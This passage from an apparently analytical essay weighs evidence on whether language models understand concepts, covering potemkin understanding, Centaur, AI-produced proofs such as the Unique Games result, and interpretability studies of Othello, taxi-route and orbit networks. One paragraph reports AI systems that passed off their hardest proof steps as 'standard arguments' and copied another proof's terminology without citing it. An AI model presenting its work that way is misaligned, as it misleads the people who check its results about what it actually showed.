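Another experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. Each model wrote an example or a non-example and then, in a fresh conversation, judged what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to ones they had got right, answer them and mark the answers. Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather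 and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not agree with this answer when marking it. On this test, however, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

### How much the gap shows

The most obvious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions all the time and can't use them, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for humans. The post's author guesses that people would still do better than the models, and counts the result as some evidence that models generalise badly. (The post also halves the error rates for writing and editing, apparently by mistake, since the paper had doubled only the rate for judgments.)

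This objection weakens the paper's argument more than its data. The claim that a correct definition is enough to show that a person understands a concept is empirical, and undergraduate essays on game theory give reason to doubt it. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a more demanding keystone, which required correct judgments as well as a definition, and found that passing it made success on ten further judgments only modestly more likely. This helps their case, because real examinations ask candidates to apply concepts as well as define them. But without human results, we can't tell how much of the gap is peculiar to machines.

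The formal definition is also very strict. A model that misjudges a single poem doesn't have *f*\*, so by this definition it has potemkin understanding of haikus. Few poets would meet that standard. How often and how badly a model goes wrong matters more than whether it ever does, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham's framework is more useful here because it allows for ordinary errors.

The figures describe only those seven models, which date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. Later work has found related gaps, though it doesn't repeat the experiment. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) gave four models problems about family relationships, once in familiar words such as "aunt" and once in invented words with their definitions supplied. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, all four did better with the familiar words. The gap was large in two models and small but detectable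 in one that got nearly everything right. Letting the models reason first often narrowed it.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character believes with applied questions about what the character will do, or whether that behavior would be reasonable. On one benchmark, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points higher on the belief questions. On another, the difference was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. Prompting and similar help closed part of the gap. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), sums up this kind of evidence by calling models' understanding in use "real but uneven". That description fits the later results better than the image of a village with no houses, because a model that could only recite definitions would not improve when given time to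 think.

### Answers without the questions

A model can also do well on a test without using the part of the test that was supposed to matter. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on the records of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people will choose across 160 experiments, including some tasks and participants that weren't in its training. Binz and colleagues suggested that a single model might capture much of human cognition.

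In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) checked whether Centaur needed a description of the task. In one of the experiments, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Centaur's input is normally the instructions, followed by a record of the trees, the person's choices and the points won. Its score depends on the probability it gives to the choice the person made.

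Liu and Ding took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and altered its input in three ways. In the first, they deleted the instructions but kept the record. In the second, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys pressed. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. If Centaur had followed that order, its predictions would have been very poor, because people don't press J every time.

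Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of them when it had only the keys people pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. For example, people may tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate. Liu and Ding compare this with multiple-choice reading tests where "all of the above" is usually right, so a model can learn to pick it without reading the passage.

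The three alterations aren't equally strong evidence. Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and a record full of other key presses is good evidence that the people weren't obeying an order to press J. A human psychologist who saw the same page would probably ignore the order too. The high score on the bare list of keys is harder to explain away. Nobody could understand the garden task from a string of letters, so that score can't come from understanding it. This doesn't prove that Centaur ignored the instructions when it had them, and its predictions were significantly better with the original text on every task. Liu and Ding grant that it is sensitive to context, though they suspect that the original wording helped because it resembled the training material.

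The experiment is about one specialised model, and Liu and Ding say it doesn't discredit the general approach. But the check they used works on any test. The tester removes the information a candidate needs to understand the question, then sees whether the score falls to the level of guessing. If it stays high, the test has poor *construct validity*, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure.

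### A reply in February

Chen, Belkin and colleagues had argued in *Nature* that success across many tests is good evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded within weeks in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in the same journal. They argue that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks measure something narrower. A benchmark isolates one skill and removes the complications of real settings. Companies also have a large financial stake in the results, so they train on the benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

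The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) relays a summary by Capraro, who says that performing well on benchmarks is different from being able to handle novelty. The article illustrates this with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learnt to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The three critics accept that the birds did well even on pictures they had never seen, but deny that this shows any flexible reasoning beyond the setting in which the birds had trained.

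Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. The researchers take this to show that the same output can come from very different processes, and that behaviour alone can't reveal which one produced it.

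The news study is a good reason to want better tests, but not to give up on testing behaviour. The researchers found the difference by looking at how confident the people and models were, and confidence is behaviour too. A test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have caught the difference that scoring only the verdicts missed. The article's economic evidence is weaker still. Slow productivity growth and disappointing returns for firms may show that businesses find AI hard to use, but many things besides a lack of intelligence or understanding could explain that.

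By February, language models had already proved some previously unsolved statements from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, a kind of result that no benchmark could explain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that the models had mostly searched through existing techniques and recombined them. They added that some of the problems were open only because hardly anyone had tried them, and both points were reasonable at the time.

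### Proofs that nobody had

Over the next nine months, AI systems proved much more significant results. In May, an OpenAI model settled a well-known geometry question about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the tools were familiar and only their application was new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". This result still fitted the February description.

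Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported the cleanest test in June, in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but hadn't published or put online. They ran the tests themselves, and about 30 experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. One proof, about equations with a random element, used a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees. None of the systems made progress on a problem in metric geometry.

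The referees also noticed that the systems tended to set out the routine parts of an argument in great detail but give little detail on the hardest step, sometimes stating that it followed from "standard arguments". The systems did best when a problem resembled a published one. Three of them solved one problem by adapting the contributor's proof of an earlier, similar result, and several solutions copied that proof's terminology without citing it.

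Then in October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central problems in the theory of computing. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems with many constraints to satisfy at once. One example is colouring a network of dots, where each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can easily find one by picking a colour for one dot and following the links. According to the conjecture, if the best colouring obeys nearly all the rules but not every one, it can be extremely hard to find a colouring that obeys even a small fraction of them.

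Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read this one the night it came out. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using "some crazy recursive construction". (A code here is a way of writing down information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors.) The new code wasn't either of the ones that people in the field would have expected. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models from 2021, and Aaronson was using it sarcastically.

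These proofs rule out the retrieval of stored answers, at least for these problems. Nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so the model can't have retrieved one. They also rule out blind search. At Shieber's figure of 32 equally likely choices per word, there are more than 10^7,500 texts of 5,000 words, too many for any computer to search for a proof. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten other open problems, and the computing for all ten would have cost about $2,000, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Something in these systems must be steering them towards promising ideas.

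If inventing a code that surprised a specialist of Moshkovitz's standing counts as recombining existing techniques, so does most human mathematics. A critic can still describe the model's work that way, but this doesn't distinguish it from human work.

### What a proof leaves open

Leyton-Brown and Shoham made an exception to their own framework for cases like this. They wrote that anyone who settled whether P equals NP would need to give no further evidence that they understood the theory of computing. The Unique Games Conjecture is close enough to that problem to raise the question of whether the exception holds.

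A person who proves such a theorem surely has a thorough grasp of the basic theory, because people can only reach the proof by learning the theory first. In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, the proof is a keystone for human beings. Their work taught us not to assume that it is also a keystone for a language model. A model could conceivably produce a brilliant proof and then fail an exercise from the second week of the course. This is easy to check, since the exercises already exist and anybody can write new ones.

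We can't work out how often a system fails from the published proofs, either, because OpenAI chose which results to release and they aren't a random sample of its attempts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. A system could make one mistake like that and still understand algebraic geometry very well, but to calculate its success rate we would also need a record of its failed attempts.

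It is also not always clear what the system was. A proof-checking program can reject a thousand bad attempts and keep the good one, so the model and checker together have an ability that the model alone may lack. People decided which problems to attempt and, for some results, tidied up the argument.

Knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why it is true. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost unreadable. It used earlier results without explaining how they could apply, given other results that seemed to rule this out, and many of its citations were irrelevant. If a student handed in such a paper, a supervisor might suspect that the student didn't fully understand it. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra what one component of the proof achieved, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from all over the paper. This exchange was close to the oral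 examination that Turing had in mind. One good answer is modest evidence, but it suggests that the problem may have been in the writing rather than the understanding.

### When a failed test misleads

A bad exam paper needn't mean that a student is bad at mathematics, and other failures may be misleading too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, note that psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what it actually does. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student can perform badly because of nerves. They argue that researchers who study language models are quick to suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but slow to suspect that a competent model has failed for some other reason.

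Sometimes a model does poorly on a test because of the test's format. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is correct English and "every child have studied" isn't, you can ask it which sentence is better, or you can measure which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank compared the two methods and found that the second often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following the grammar, as Lupyan's example of a five-year-old shows.

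Comparisons with people can be lopsided in the same way. One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

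A model may also need more time to reach the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big, and it had to fill in what was too big. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. An examiner who had stopped it early would have marked it down for lacking common sense.

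A system can also contain a competent mechanism and still perform badly, because a worse one affects its answers too. Researchers trained a small network to do clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 is 2) and found that it had developed a general method while its scores on new sums were still poor. Answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the machine achieved it in a way humans wouldn't. Block made the same point with his Martians. If a model has a general method for addition, it can add, even if no child would add that way.

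The danger is that a defender can explain away any failure. For example, a model may solve puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but do much worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf favour this reply, but it is acceptable only because it predicts that scores should recover if the model has a way to count. They also require the extra demand to be distinct from the ability being tested. Counting letters meets this requirement, since a person could be good at analogies and bad at counting.

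Some of the potemkins might be explained in a similar way. A language model reads text in chunks and has never heard a rhyme, so it could misjudge which words rhyme even if it understands what ABAB means. Researchers could test this by supplying the pronunciations. It is harder to explain why a model that can define the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with something because of what you have already spent on it, fails to spot it in plain English. Even there, the experts who labelled the Reddit posts had to infer what a stranger was thinking from a few lines of complaint, and they may sometimes have been wrong.

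## What looking inside a model can add

A system can score well on a test without having the ability being tested, or score badly despite having it, so behaviour often leaves more than one explanation open. Anybody can tell how the two programs for falling objects work by reading their code, because one is a table and the other is a formula. Nobody can read a language model that way, because its file is mostly billions of unlabelled numbers. But researchers can record every calculation the model does with those numbers, and change the calculations while it runs, which they can't do with a brain. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

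### Three levels of evidence

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* sorts the evidence into three levels and illustrates them with a test from child psychology. In the test, Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Children are asked where he will look for it.

In a behavioural test, a researcher asks the model the question and marks its answer. "Blue" is correct, but the story may have been in the model's training text.

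At the next level, a researcher reads information from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as the model processes the story. The researcher trains a probe, a small separate program, to work out from the activations alone where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is, rather than where it actually is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that distinction.

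Researchers can test the mechanism by changing the model's activations. If making them encode the belief that the object is in the green cupboard causes the model to answer "green", the encoded belief helps cause the answer. The textbook describes this as the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, and the rarest.

The simplest probes are linear. They compute

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. A positive score means that the information is present. A linear probe can do so little by itself that when it succeeds, the model must have done most of the work.

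### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known experiment to use all three levels concerns the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

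Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. They gave the model no board or rules and trained it only to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

The model might have memorised games, so the researchers trained a fresh copy on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

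They then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A more flexible kind of probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network, so it wasn't simply computing the board from traces of the moves in the activations.

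Finally, they edited the board by altering the activations until the probe's output showed one square changed, such as a white disc turned black, and then let the network continue. In 1,000 such cases, they compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned from any training game which moves are legal in an unreachable position, so it seems to have worked them out from the board it represented.

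Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, retell Li's comparison. A crow outside the window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. They rearrange a few, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as "black" or "white". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify them as "mine" or "yours" instead, where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated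 edits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

A complete lookup table for Othello would also produce legal moves, but it would contain no representation of the board that anyone could edit. If Block is right that the processing behind an answer matters, finding an editable representation inside a model is the kind of evidence he needs.

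### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

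Their main study took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and turned each route into a list of directions such as "N NW E". Some networks were trained on the shortest routes and others on random walks. All the networks almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

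The researchers then tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They also tested whether the network accepted the same onward routes after two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination. The random-walk network did so only half the time. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

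All of these tests scored only the networks' output. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and concluded instead that it had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position. They could reliably read the taxi's current position from the network at 99.6% of intersections. When they changed that position to a different corner, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new corner. They could also recover most of the connections between streets.

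The model lost track of its position because it stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true corner weakens and the pattern for another corner can take over. Such rides were common in the tests but very rare in training, so the errors weren't scattered at random, which was the assumption behind the comparison map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

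They also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. A network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn, which helps explain why counting legal turns revealed so little.

The network trained on shortest routes is another matter:

| | Trained on random walks | Trained on shortest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turns that are legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
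| Valid routes when 10% of turns are forced detours | 100% | 6% |
| Intersections where a probe reads the position reliably | 99.6% | 12.7% |
| Intersections to which an edit usually moves the taxi | 94.0% | 14.9% |

(The detours forced the taxi to take the legal turn that the network had ranked lowest.)

The two networks are completely different inside, although they look the same on the original test. Researchers could already tell them apart by testing them with detours. The internal evidence showed why the routes were bad and corrected the one mistaken inference from behaviour, that bad routes meant a bad map. The case resembles Millière and Rathkopf's examples of systems that perform badly for reasons other than a lack of competence, except that here the researchers found the reason and could partly fix it.

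### Kepler or Newton

A network can predict well and still have the wrong kind of world model. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learnt to predict orbits has learnt something more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

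Researchers trained a neural network on simulated solar systems until it predicted positions accurately, even in systems it had never seen. Then they gave it a little further training to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They reasoned that a network that had already found Newton's law would need only a few examples, but it predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions was a nonsensical law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

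Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore had no information about which bins were neighbours. By the end it had learned only roughly which positions were close together, so it couldn't find a force that depends on distance.

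Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Given a long record of past positions, the network worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve. Given only the most recent positions, it worked more like Newton, developing internal representations of the force. Both versions predict orbits, so the difference between their methods shows up only when researchers look inside the network.

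The Keplerian version arguably understands something, since Kepler understood a good deal about orbits and a network needs only an ellipse to predict them. The internal evidence suggests that the network understands the shape of an orbit but not the force that keeps the planet in it.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz try to interpret such findings, starting from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own mechanism.

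Understanding a concept means recognising the same thing under many descriptions. A model does this with a "feature", a direction in the space of its activations. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in descriptions that didn't name it and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge, with a "beautiful orange color".

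Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts. A model's weights can store fixed facts as links between features, so that a strongly active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also activates "San Francisco". For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz cite the Othello network, which updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

At the highest tier, a model grasps a principle that ties many facts together, using a compact "circuit" to work out answers it would otherwise have to memorise. The evidence comes from "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal workings usually become simpler at about the same time. In these terms, LOOK-UP has a collection of facts about falling objects, while EQUATION has the principle that connects them.

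The two philosophers add that the higher mechanisms don't replace the cruder ones. A model may use memorised phrases, shallow correlations and a real model of the world side by side. The Othello network does this. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board. When few squares are empty, some simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both methods at once.

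If a model has several mechanisms for related tasks, the useful question is which one it uses for a given task. A model might explain a rhyme scheme correctly using one mechanism, then use another to write the poem and get the rhymes wrong. This would account for some cases of potemkin understanding. Finding a good mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it on the next question.

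### What a probe can get wrong

A probe is itself a trained program, and a powerful one might learn to work out the answer instead of reading it from the model. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from any record of the moves. This is why the comparison with an untrained network mattered, and why the later success with linear probes, which can compute much less on their own, was reassuring.

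A network may also not use information that researchers can read from it. Chen and Grimm's student, whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it, is a human example. Vafa and colleagues note that when activations would support several different accounts of the world, a probe can't show which one the network relies on. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of each intersection very accurately from the taxi network, but they say they haven't shown that the network uses this layout.

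Interventions are the best answer, though they have limits too. An edit shows that a representation can drive the output, but not how much it contributes when nobody interferes, particularly if another pathway is active at the same time. And forcing a feature to ten times its normal maximum creates a state far from anything that occurs in ordinary use.

Different measurements can also give very different figures for the same kind of network. In the 2024 taxi study, a probe correctly identified the current intersection in 91% of examples for the network trained on shortest routes. The table above gives 12.7%, from a later study, for the same kind of network. Either figure alone would be misleading. They don't contradict each other, because the later study used a different method and counted the share of intersections that it could read at least 90% of the time.

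Someone then has to decide which mechanisms count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who points out that the position of the jet stream can be read from the state of a climate model, although nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They reply that the network stores the Othello board in a simple form, that the stored layout resembles the real board, and that it drives the network's moves. The last point is the strongest, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model would change the model's forecast too. A causal role therefore can't be enough for understanding, unless we accept that the climate model has some understanding.

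Beckmann and Queloz can say that understanding also requires flexibility across many tasks, which a climate model lacks. That requirement seems sensible, but it makes understanding depend partly on behaviour again.

### Whether internal findings need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that interpretability has always needed behaviour. They discuss beliefs, desires and intentions, but much of their argument applies to understanding too.

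Some researchers have tried to find a model's beliefs by training a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed when the sentences contained "not", so it can't have been tracking truth in general. Even a probe that handled negation might be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept a client's story for the purposes of a trial without believing it. During the trial, she relies on the story and keeps her other statements consistent with it, just as she would if she believed it. To find out whether she does, we would have to watch her elsewhere, perhaps when she decides whether to lend the client money. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect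 such differences, and that researchers need to vary the context and the stakes and see what the model does.

In a comparison borrowed from neuroscience, someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never guess that flight exists. Researchers have to know what birds do before they can ask what feathers contribute.

The Othello experiment supports Friedman and Duede up to a point. The researchers could call a direction in the activations "mine" only because it matched real boards, and because changing it changed the moves in the way the rules required. But the taxi study counts against them, because the researchers had plenty of evidence of behaviour in unusual conditions and still drew the wrong conclusion about the random-walk network's map. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal methods, and their argument is best read as a case against using those methods alone.

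Internal evidence therefore has to be interpreted as carefully as test results. Like an exam, a probe has a sample, a score and rival explanations, and researchers have to show that it measures what they claim. Internal evidence is still useful because it tends to mislead in different ways. A model may pass an exam because the questions were in its training text, but having seen them won't usually give it an internal representation of a game board that responds correctly to edits.

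Looking inside a model could raise the odds calculated earlier, which were 2 to 1 in favor of understanding after a machine passed the written test. Suppose that experiments with probes and edits would find the right structure in 9 out of 10 machines that understand the subject and 1 out of 10 that pass without understanding it. Finding the structure would then multiply the odds by 9, to 18 to 1. These numbers are invented too, and the 1 in 10 rate would be just as hard to check as the machine's pass rate was. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience might expect to find the structure equally often in machines that understand and machines that don't, in which case finding it wouldn't change the odds.

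### How far the method reaches

The clearest results come from small, closed domains. An Othello board has only 64 squares, and researchers could compare the network's map of Manhattan with the correct one. Nobody has a comparable reference for grief or for how judges decide cases, so it is much harder to know what to train a probe to find.

*Agentic Large Language Models* surveys the evidence by subject. For world models, evidence is growing at all three levels, but only in limited settings such as board games. For language understanding, there is extensive behavioural evidence but little from interventions. For models that act as agents, with tools and memory, there is almost no internal evidence. Interventions require access to a model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for the leading systems. When developers study their own models, others can't easily repeat the work.

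Even with full access, the task is very hard. Language models seem to store their features in overlapping patterns, as the taxi network does with its intersections. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a single neuron may help to represent dozens or hundreds of features, so nobody can tell what it stands for by looking at it alone. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations so that only a few entries are active at a time. They used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature and millions of others in the same model. But researchers still disagree about whether the features these tools find are the ones the model uses.

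A partial account of how a model works can still support a specific claim about it. Nanda and colleagues didn't explain everything the Othello network does, but they have good evidence that it uses an internal representation of the board. Researchers would need to know much more about the rest of a model to support a negative claim, such as that it has no mechanism for understanding how two drugs interact, or that it never relies on a crude shortcut when a patient asks about them.

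## When a stricter test is fair and when it is a moved goalpost

Researchers can't yet tell whether a leading model understands grief or drug interactions by looking inside it, so most of the argument is still about tests. Often, someone names a task that supposedly requires understanding, a machine does it, and someone else says it was never a good test. Adopting a stricter test is fair if a specific explanation other than understanding could account for the machine's success, but critics who adopt one only because the machine passed the old test are moving the goalposts.

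### A hypothesis in retreat

In their *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues make the charge most sharply, against the view that language models only recombine patterns from their training text. As Johnson explains, this view implies that models must fail on truly new problems. When a model solves one, a defender of the view can always say that the problem wasn't new enough and name a harder one. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that a hypothesis defended this way after each success has become dogma.

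According to Johnson, they also complain that some of the stricter standards come from industry leaders, who demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries for the sake of profit, though we don't ask this much of individual people. Belkin adds that the subject is emotionally charged because it threatens our standing as uniquely intelligent. That might explain why some people resist the conclusion, but an anxious critic can still find a real flaw in a test.

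*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two possible explanations for why flawless conversation and translation stopped being unquestioned signs of intelligence once computers could do them. People may have changed the definition to keep computers out or, more charitably, they may have learned something about what intelligence is.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the second reading in 2022. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had published simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and others predicted that later models would get them right. Pinker replied that he saw the questions as experiments testing the hypothesis that the human capacity for language works like GPT-3, not as a bet on which the two critics' case depended. He argued that scientists don't fix one permanent benchmark for an empirical question, because they need more sensitive instruments as they learn more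 and new theories compete.

In science generally, it is fair to follow one test with a stricter one. A doctor, for example, can fairly order a scan after a clear blood test. But if she had told the patient that a clear blood test would rule the disease out, she owes him an explanation for ordering the scan.

Pinker's reply also defends a narrower claim, that models don't learn language as we do. His evidence was that GPT-3 had learned from half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. That remains evidence for his claim however many questions a model answers correctly. But it doesn't show that models lack understanding, because Block's Martians could understand things without working as we do, and so might a machine. A critic who wants a more sensitive test of *understanding* has to say what the old test failed to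 detect.

### How long the test can take the blame

Critics can reasonably keep a belief after a prediction based on it fails. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people who explain away contrary evidence aren't always reasoning badly, because a prediction usually depends on several beliefs at once. A critic who predicts that a model will fail a test believes both that the model doesn't understand the subject and that passing requires understanding it. If the model passes, at least one of these beliefs is false, and it makes sense to suspect the less certain one more.

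Suppose that a critic is 90% sure that the model doesn't understand and 60% sure that the test is sound. If the test is flawed, a model without understanding has an even chance of exploiting the flaw. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If a model that understands always passes, each pass divides the odds against understanding by five:

| Tests passed | Odds against understanding | Chance that the model doesn't understand |
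|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.07 to 1 | 7% |

After the model passes the first test, the critic's confidence that the test is sound falls from 60% to about 21%. The critic can therefore reasonably say once that the test was probably flawed and the model probably doesn't understand. But a critic who says this three times and is still 90% sure that the model doesn't understand is no longer taking the test results into account.

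The table assumes that each test has its own flaws. If all three tests used questions that were already online, a model that had memorised the answers to one might well have memorised the others, so the later passes would add very little evidence. A critic who names a flaw that the tests share can therefore justify doubting the model for longer. The next test should then remove that flaw, and the critic should count a pass as evidence of understanding.

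Critics can also avoid moving the goalpost by never giving tests any weight. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and that recent audits of benchmarks seriously undermine the case built on rising scores. People who hold that view on theoretical grounds aren't moving a goalpost, since they never accepted that passing a test would show understanding. But if they give high scores no weight, they can't use low scores on the same benchmarks as evidence against understanding. If failing a test would make understanding less likely, passing it must make understanding at least slightly more likely.

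### Chess

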